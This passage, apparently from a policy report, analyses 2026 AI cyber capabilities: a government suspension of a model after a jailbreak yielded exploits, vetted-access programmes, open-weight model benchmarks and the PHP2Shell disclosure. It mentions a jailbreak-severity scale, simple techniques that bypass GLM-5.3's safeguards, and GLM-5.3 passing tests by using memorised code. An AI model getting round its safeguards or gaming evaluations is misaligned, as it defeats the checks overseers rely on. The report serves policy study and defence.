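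Anthropic has the better evidence on severity, although it ran the comparisons itself. Its account also changed slightly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the exploit demonstration appeared in the later account. Under Anthropic's own rules, Fable 5 should block the automatic generation of exploits, so the safeguard failed, even if the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

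The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the technique's severity, the fix disrupts programmers' work to withhold help they could get from weaker models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong.

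To avoid another dispute of this kind, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a 0 regardless of the other three criteria, and by Anthropic's account this would include Amazon's.

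A shared severity scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than whether a jailbreak exists, since one nearly always will. Its weakness is that ratings depend on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that December would have been rated high, but the same output today would be rated 0 because every scanner detects it. By the same logic, if one developer carelessly released a dangerous model, the severity ratings of every other developer's jailbreaks would immediately fall.

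### What happened to vetted defenders abroad

The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of vetting. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received access ten days before the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The US government had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many overseas. All of them lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June.

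The immediate damage was probably small. Members had had Mythos 5 for only three days, and the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so they should still have had Mythos Preview. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners when Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign defenders without Mythos 5 could use Fable 5, but its classifiers would block much of the work Anthropic had approved them to do.

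This is a poor way to protect even American systems, because they share so much software with systems in other countries. When a German company finds and reports a flaw in the Linux kernel, the fix also protects American servers.

The government did have one specific concern about the foreign members. After the government approved the 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut the company off when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

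This case is a good argument for involving governments in vetting, since an intelligence agency may know about foreign ties that a developer can't see. It does little to justify the June order, because a single request was enough to deal with one doubtful member.

Politicians abroad concluded that they could no longer rely on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Nolan reports that the episode renewed calls for countries to control their own AI. A defender whose access can end in an afternoon has to keep another tool ready, so vetted access is worth less even after it is restored.

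### Who decides who is trusted

On the day Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how the labs had gained power over the cybersecurity industry by choosing which defenders got the best models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Within weeks, the White House had taken over part of the labs' power to decide who got access.

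The US system for overseeing frontier AI models is formally voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But that clause doesn't limit what the government may do under other laws, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

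On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of federally vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. In July, a CNBC report that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited a source who said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future releases, including those in programmes like Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

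The government denies this. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that companies choose whether to submit models for testing, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them.

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, argues that the framework nonetheless works as a licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

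For the strongest models, Conner's description seems right. An official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and every developer had just seen what happened to a company that refused a request. But this system lacks some advantages of a proper licensing system, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called it opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

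The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export order continued that dispute. Sacks denied any connection. The later limits on GPT-5.6 somewhat support his denial, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the administration.

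Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, it made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a common security standard for the industry.

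Early access is probably the most useful of these commitments, because officials can raise objections before hundreds of millions of people start using a model. But Anthropic made them after negotiating over whether it could sell its best product, so they are hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense.

Neither a developer nor a government is an ideal judge of who should be trusted. A developer has a commercial interest in whom it approves. A government knows more about foreign threats, but it has political quarrels and puts its own country's defenders first. When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such work, and the events of June strengthened the case for one.

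### Mythos for more defenders

In August Anthropic tried another way of limiting the model, by controlling its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't give the model instructions, such as telling it to write an exploit. Anthropic also planned to let security firms build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

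This suits organisations that need results and have nobody to run a powerful model. A report on an unfixed flaw would still help an attacker, so the protection depends on customers scanning only their own code.

On 6 October Anthropic made direct access much broader. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models with fewer restrictions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
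|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, exploit development | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

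In April, Anthropic offered a Mythos model to about 50 organisations. By October, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a government ID could apply for access to one and hope for an answer in two days. This is close to the wide, verified access that OpenAI argued for in the spring. The access restores much of what Fable 5's classifiers block for defenders, though exploit development still requires the second tier.

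Some of the conditions address weaknesses in vetting. In-house red teams, which test their own employer's systems by attacking them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every organisation in the upper two tiers must attest that it runs background checks and controls staff devices. An attestation is only a promise, but Anthropic also asks Red Team applicants for evidence such as professional certifications or test reports. If enforced by his employer, these rules might have stopped a professional who attacked companies that had never hired him.

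The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for rejecting an applicant. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This caution is sensible where those customers have an offensive mission, though government red teams can still apply.

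The programme also makes it clearer who decides on access. Anthropic runs the first two tiers and reviews each new application for the third, which offers the least restricted version, with the US government. A foreign electricity company applying for the third tier must therefore satisfy both. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for current models.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, when it judged that its safeguards weren't ready. The company will presumably decide for itself when the filters are good enough, as it did before releasing Fable 5.

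### Whether rivals followed

In a race to the top, other developers would copy Anthropic's safeguards or improve on them. Access rules did become more alike during 2026, but Anthropic often wasn't leading. OpenAI began verifying users' identities in February and introduced its two Daybreak tiers in August, two months before Anthropic introduced its three. Google started its own programme for vetted defenders in September. Tiers also let a company sell its strongest model to more people, so rivals had a commercial reason to adopt them even without an example to follow.

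In September, OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities out of its public release, much as Anthropic had split Fable 5 from Mythos 5. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, but its own framework already required strong safeguards for a model it rated as Critical. The severity scale is clearer evidence of cooperation, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all helping to write it, although a draft standard requires little of them.

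The more expensive steps don't fit the theory well. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because of government pressure. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development in August, more than three months before Anthropic announced its pause.

The export order may even have discouraged other labs from following Anthropic's example. Anthropic had been unusually open about how dangerous its models could be, and it was the first to lose one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make labs less willing to be frank with the government about their models. But a lab that expects officials to test its safeguards has more reason to make them good, particularly since OpenAI soon came under the same pressure.

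The November pause should be a better test because it could cost Anthropic sales. In early December it was only days old, too soon to judge how rivals would respond. If they keep releasing new models to the public while Anthropic holds back, Anthropic's customers can switch, and the company will be under pressure to decide that its filters are ready.

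## Comparable models outside the vetted programmes

Anthropic can restrict only its own models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The model can write working exploits for most of the recent software flaws Moonshot tried it on. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run it without applying for access, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Vetted programmes keep dangerous abilities from attackers only while models with public weights remain clearly weaker than the restricted ones.

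### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot trained it further. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. For the public version, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this seems doubtful, since someone must have chosen to include the security tasks.

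Moonshot compared the two versions on an internal test of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, then had three attempts to run code of its own choosing with the software's defences on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models.

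| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced the model's gain over K3 by only about a sixth. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably general programming skill, which is also how Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's abilities.

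K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test is probably less alarming than it sounds. The earlier K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when the British and American government institutes tested it on ExploitBench in July, it didn't achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable US models did so on 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot's test is evidently much easier, so K3.1 Pro's score on it doesn't show that the model matches Mythos.

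Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check that comparison because it depends on Moonshot's internal test. By Moonshot's own figures, the released model is also weaker than DeepSeek's. The filtering kept Moonshot's release from increasing the cyber capability available in open-weight models, but an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

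### What filtering can do once the weights are public

Filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a model that refuses to write exploits may still have the ability, and that people who have the weights can often reverse the training easily. A filtered model has learned less, so someone who wants the missing skill has to train it again, which takes more expertise and computing power than removing refusals.

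But much of the relevant material, such as vulnerability reports and published exploits, is freely available. Anyone retraining K3.1 Pro would also start with a model that programs very well, and Moonshot's comparison shows at least 9.5 points to regain. K3.1 Pro is based on a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, so retraining it would be too expensive for most criminals. A government or a large criminal group could afford it, though the criminal group would do it only if it thought the extra skill was worth the money.

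Moonshot could have removed more of the model's offensive cyber skill only by cutting into the programming data, and it is selling the model's programming ability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, including the teams checking old code whom Moonshot cites as a reason for releasing the weights. Moonshot had to get the filtering right before publication because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

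Still, Moonshot gave up some capability and published the higher score that its customers couldn't get. The Chinese developer Z.ai had taken a different approach in August. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. That head start was much shorter than the 90 days the differential access framework suggested for major software makers.

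### How far behind the open-weight models are

GLM-5.3 was the main reason for reports that open-weight models had caught up. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's claim that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. The comparison is fair but limited, because CyberGym is nearly saturated and can hardly distinguish between good models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

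DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind, and far short of Mythos 5. AISI found that it performed about as well on 70 short tests of particular cyber skills as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. It did worse than an even weaker Claude model at attacking a simulated company network.

That network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, got to step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company because it has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through the network.

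The gap was widest in exploit development. In the ExploitGym results from May, GLM-5.1 exploited 4 of 898 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157. By the end of September, Anthropic thought that open-weight models had reached Mythos Preview's level. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the Chinese model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

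Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to present open-weight models as dangerous. Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in some respects but weaker overall. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security lab Irregular ran the model through 13 attack scenarios with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most about 23% of its runs. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark.

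In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's combined index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Those models came out before Mythos Preview.

| Kind of task | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests of particular skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
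| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Building exploits, on the figures Blanco gives | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacking a simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| Combined index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

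The first and fourth rows come from AISI, which had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, so the estimate of four months doesn't depend on AISI's tests alone. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

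These figures compare models, but defenders' head starts also depend on when they got access. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June had about three months. A researcher who applied under the new rules in October had no head start over GLM-5.3, although the Mythos model available by then was stronger.

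### Why exploits took longer

A search for vulnerabilities can succeed even if thousands of attempts fail. The searcher can run a model on many parts of a program at once and keep only the promising results, so a weaker model can partly make up for its lower success rate with more attempts, especially if it is cheap. AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher used K3 to find new vulnerabilities soon after its release.

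An exploit for a well-defended program, by contrast, needs many steps that all have to work, so small differences in reliability matter much more. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports this pattern in some runs, where K3 did relevant vulnerability research but never demonstrated that a flaw caused a security breach. The missing ability may have little to do with security. When a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

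The gap in discovery may also be larger than the tests suggest, because models can remember the code they are tested on. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original version can compare it with the altered one and see what changed. That wouldn't help with a real zero-day, which is usually in the original too. Irregular has also seen closed models do this, so the effect doesn't necessarily favour open-weight models.

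The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another possible explanation. A developer can distil only what a rival's model will output, and the public versions of the strongest closed models block most requests for exploits. There is some evidence against this. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat it on ten private break-in tests that required finding and exploiting real flaws. Several targets were websites or business systems, which may take far fewer steps to exploit than a browser. The head start for such attacks could be close to zero.

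### AISLE's test of small models

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security startup AISLE argued that much smaller models could already do the part of its work that had impressed people most. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap open-weight models. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quotes the results. All eight models detected the flaw Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out most of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

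The obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the hard part by locating the flaw. Anthropic's model had to search an entire operating system, but readers in evelinag's (2026) discussion thread on *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* pointed out that AISLE gave its models the flawed function directly, often with a hint about what to consider.

The same commenter noted that the models caught all 18 flawed samples but also wrongly flagged 12 of 18 sound ones. That error rate would make a search of a whole program almost useless. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model with those rates would catch all 10 but also raise about 6,660 false alarms, and someone would have to check every alert.

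AISLE answers that nobody runs Mythos Preview on a whole operating system without help either. It argues that a good harness matters more than the model, because the harness divides the code into pieces, supplies the hints and checks the results. AISLE sells such a system, but it has results to support the argument. In *"Mythos" at Home*, AISLE reports finding three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl.

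These later searches covered real programs, so they largely answer the objection for AISLE's system as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about small models alone. An attacker who downloads a small model still has to build the system around it, which a competent team could do but a beginner probably couldn't. The test also involved only recognising flaws, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could exploit them.

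### Saxe's case against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the reasoning behind vetted programmes is backwards. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that the effect of a new cyber ability on security depends on who adopts it, how they use it and how quickly. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it.

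Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so AI changes little for that team, while defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt new tools quickly. Attackers can also take open-weight models that are only a few months behind the closed ones, remove the safety training and train them further for attack, so they are unlikely to depend on closed models, whose developers watch for misuse and can block attackers. Restricting closed models therefore mostly affects defenders. Saxe would make these models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

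The argument against restricting access is strongest for finding vulnerabilities. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, stopping a small company from searching its own code with a closed model of similar ability protects nobody. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it.

The argument is weaker for exploit development. If the best attackers can already get into any network, most of the danger comes from people who can't yet do so, and easy-to-use models could greatly increase the number who can. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and K3 completed it on its own once in ten attempts. At GLM-5.2's price per run, ten attempts would cost about $460. Many people with a motive to attack could afford that, but very few have the skills of a professional hacker. Saxe notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been around for years without transforming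 crime, but those tools mostly helped criminals do what they could already do.

A delay of a few months can also have lasting benefits. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, no model an attacker gets later will help exploit that flaw against them. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox, for example, came several months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Organisations that take longer than the delay to install fixes benefit much less.

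Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would give attackers more capability, but thinks it would be more dangerous for democratic countries to run much of their computing on models under China's indirect control. This is a serious argument about dependence, but it conflicts with his case for making closed models widely available, which is that their developers can monitor them. Nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own machines.

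### What attackers have used

The best-known case from 2025 involved a closed model. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* summarises Anthropic's report that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a campaign against about 30 targets worldwide. The criminals who broke into a French retail chain with a stolen key were also using a commercial AI service. So some attackers use models whose developers can monitor them, although Saxe reasoned that attackers would mostly avoid such models.

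In 2026, attackers showed signs of shifting towards open tools. Axios, citing the security company Dream, reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. An agent's software can be open-source even if its underlying model is closed, so the attackers may not have had an open-weight model.

It is hard to tell how common either kind of attack is. A company like Anthropic can search its own records for misuse, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records of what people do with it. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of attackers who use closed models.

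The damage so far seems limited. Saxe reads the threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that AI has mostly improved existing methods, particularly deception and research on targets. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October, more than a month after its weights became public. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

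The lack of known attacks suggests that attackers don't make serious use of a new model as soon as they can download it, though one month is a short time and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. If attackers need a few months to adopt it, defenders have that much longer to fix their systems. The developers can't count on this delay, because it depends on how quickly criminals and spies learn to use the tools.

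The safeguards on GLM-5.3 and K3 probably won't slow attackers down. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but didn't work against Claude with its safeguards on. Irregular's version of GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks, and K3's safeguards didn't stop the government testers.

### How soon is "soon", and would it have happened anyway?

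Premise 1 is that attackers will soon have comparable models anyway. By August 2026, this was probably true for finding flaws. Open-weight models seem to have come close to Mythos Preview at exploit development in about five months, though they were still less reliable at long attacks. This timing fits the developers' argument fairly well, because waiting would not have kept the ability from attackers for years, and five months gave the first partners time to do useful work.

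The premise that comparable models are available outside the vetted programmes is less convincing for the newest models. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and nothing published by early December shows an open-weight model with comparable abilities. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could appear between March and June 2027. But the lag has changed before, and each figure covers only one or two models. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, and within weeks GLM-5.3 had made much of that jump.

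The claim that attackers will get comparable models anyway is harder to defend. If Chinese developers catch up partly by distilling American models, the restricted models help to create the threat that their developers use to justify them. Anthropic's September report included a distillation case involving its newest models, so this is possible, although nobody has published an estimate of how much time distillation saves. Attackers also get comparable models for free only because other developers decide to publish them. Moonshot removed some of K3.1 Pro's skill before release, and Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3's weights private for longer than two weeks.

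## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the time it takes to patch

Premise 5 of the defensive justification is that a head start of a few months helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find. The premise's most public test came in October 2026, when researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. WordPress, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia all run on it. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to take control of a server without logging in. Every version of PHP from the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

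### Ten weeks of secrecy

Patch the Planet is a scheme in which OpenAI and several security firms help open-source projects find and fix flaws. One of those firms, Calif, began auditing PHP on 30 July. According to Calif's *php2shell*, the firm's researchers didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. They found the first signs of a serious flaw within days, after asking questions based on a PHP specialist's 2004 discoveries.

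Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. These dates come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which pays for some of the language's development and security work.

Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) also gives that model a key role. Sol is on general sale, but Calif may have had Daybreak access to it as a partner in an OpenAI programme. The Next Web reported that researchers also used Google models.

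That slightly complicates the case for restricted models. The PHP Foundation had helped arrange a scan of PHP with the restricted Claude Mythos earlier in the year. The problem was already in the code, but nobody showed how dangerous it was until August. The comparison is imperfect because Calif's researchers had a good idea of where to look, but that seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

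PHP's developers planned to release the fixes on about 22 October. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and the team moved the release forward by a day. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the team announced a release time but not which versions were vulnerable, and said it could publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began. The fixes came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the numbers began circulating.

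Many operators didn't want to risk staying online. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes governments across Europe taking servers offline. These were precautions, and Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warns against treating the downtime as evidence that anyone had hacked those sites.

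InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes were released. The attempt came three days before the catalogue numbers leaked, so whoever made it had either heard about the flaws privately or found them independently. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release.

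By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". On 4 November, Tom's Hardware published Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, under a much more alarming headline that said an exploit "ravages servers". Attackers may have improved their tools by then, but a headline is weak evidence of widespread damage.

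### Five steps from discovery to safety

To protect people from a flaw, someone has to confirm it, report it, write a fix, release the fix and install it. The PHP case had delays at every step, and the longest came before anyone had confirmed that the flaw was dangerous.

In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless bug in how PHP behaved when it ran out of memory. In 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, a PHP developer found signs that this kind of error could be serious. Nobody could demonstrate the attacks people imagined, and problems with a clear impact took priority. In August 2026 Calif, OpenAI and Wiz provided the missing evidence, and fixing the bug became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

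Discovery alone had left the flaw unfixed for two years. Exploit development, the skill that AI developers restrict most tightly, got it fixed. In *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account of its discoveries, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) judge that building the exploits was near the limit of what human researchers could practically do. With frontier models, the Wiz researchers could develop exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours.

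A vulnerability report takes little time to send, but someone has to read it. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

**Writing a fix.** PHP's developers had several possible fixes from 2024 onwards, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing software, others would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. A model can draft all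 of these fixes in an afternoon, but people still have to decide which drawback to accept.

Even after 11 August, with several people working full time and eventually through weekends, the fix took another 71 days.

Most operators install PHP as a ready-made package instead of building it from source. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages when the schedule changed. Daniel Scherzer, whom the foundation had hired in September, published the code changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

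The team also had to decide whom to tell in advance. Cloudflare, Akamai, Google, Microsoft and others got early notice so that they could prepare temporary protections for customers who couldn't update immediately. Telling more organisations protects more people on the first day but also increases the risk of a leak. For illustration, if 30 organisations are told and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since used the PHP case to develop a five-stage disclosure plan in which maintainers decide who learns first.

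According to InfoQ, operators spent the day the PHP update was released working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. The developers of Node.js, which many websites also depend on, had announced a security release for the same day.

Wiz has the best measurements of what happened next. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 27 October the number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see on the internet had fallen by about 67%, and the number of organisations with at least one such machine by 47.9%. The second figure is lower because an organisation that fixes 99 of its 100 servers still counts as vulnerable. Some of the decline came from operators taking machines offline or blocking access to them, and changes in what Wiz scanned could also have affected the numbers.

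That is fast for software used this widely, although about half the affected organisations were still exposed after a week of international news coverage. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that researchers disclosed another related flaw within days, and that PHP didn't issue an emergency fix for it. Gonzales (2026) reports in *PHP Releases Critical Security Patches* that more security updates followed on 19 November. Wiz's researchers think the code probably contains further variants that nobody has recorded.

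### What a published fix tells attackers

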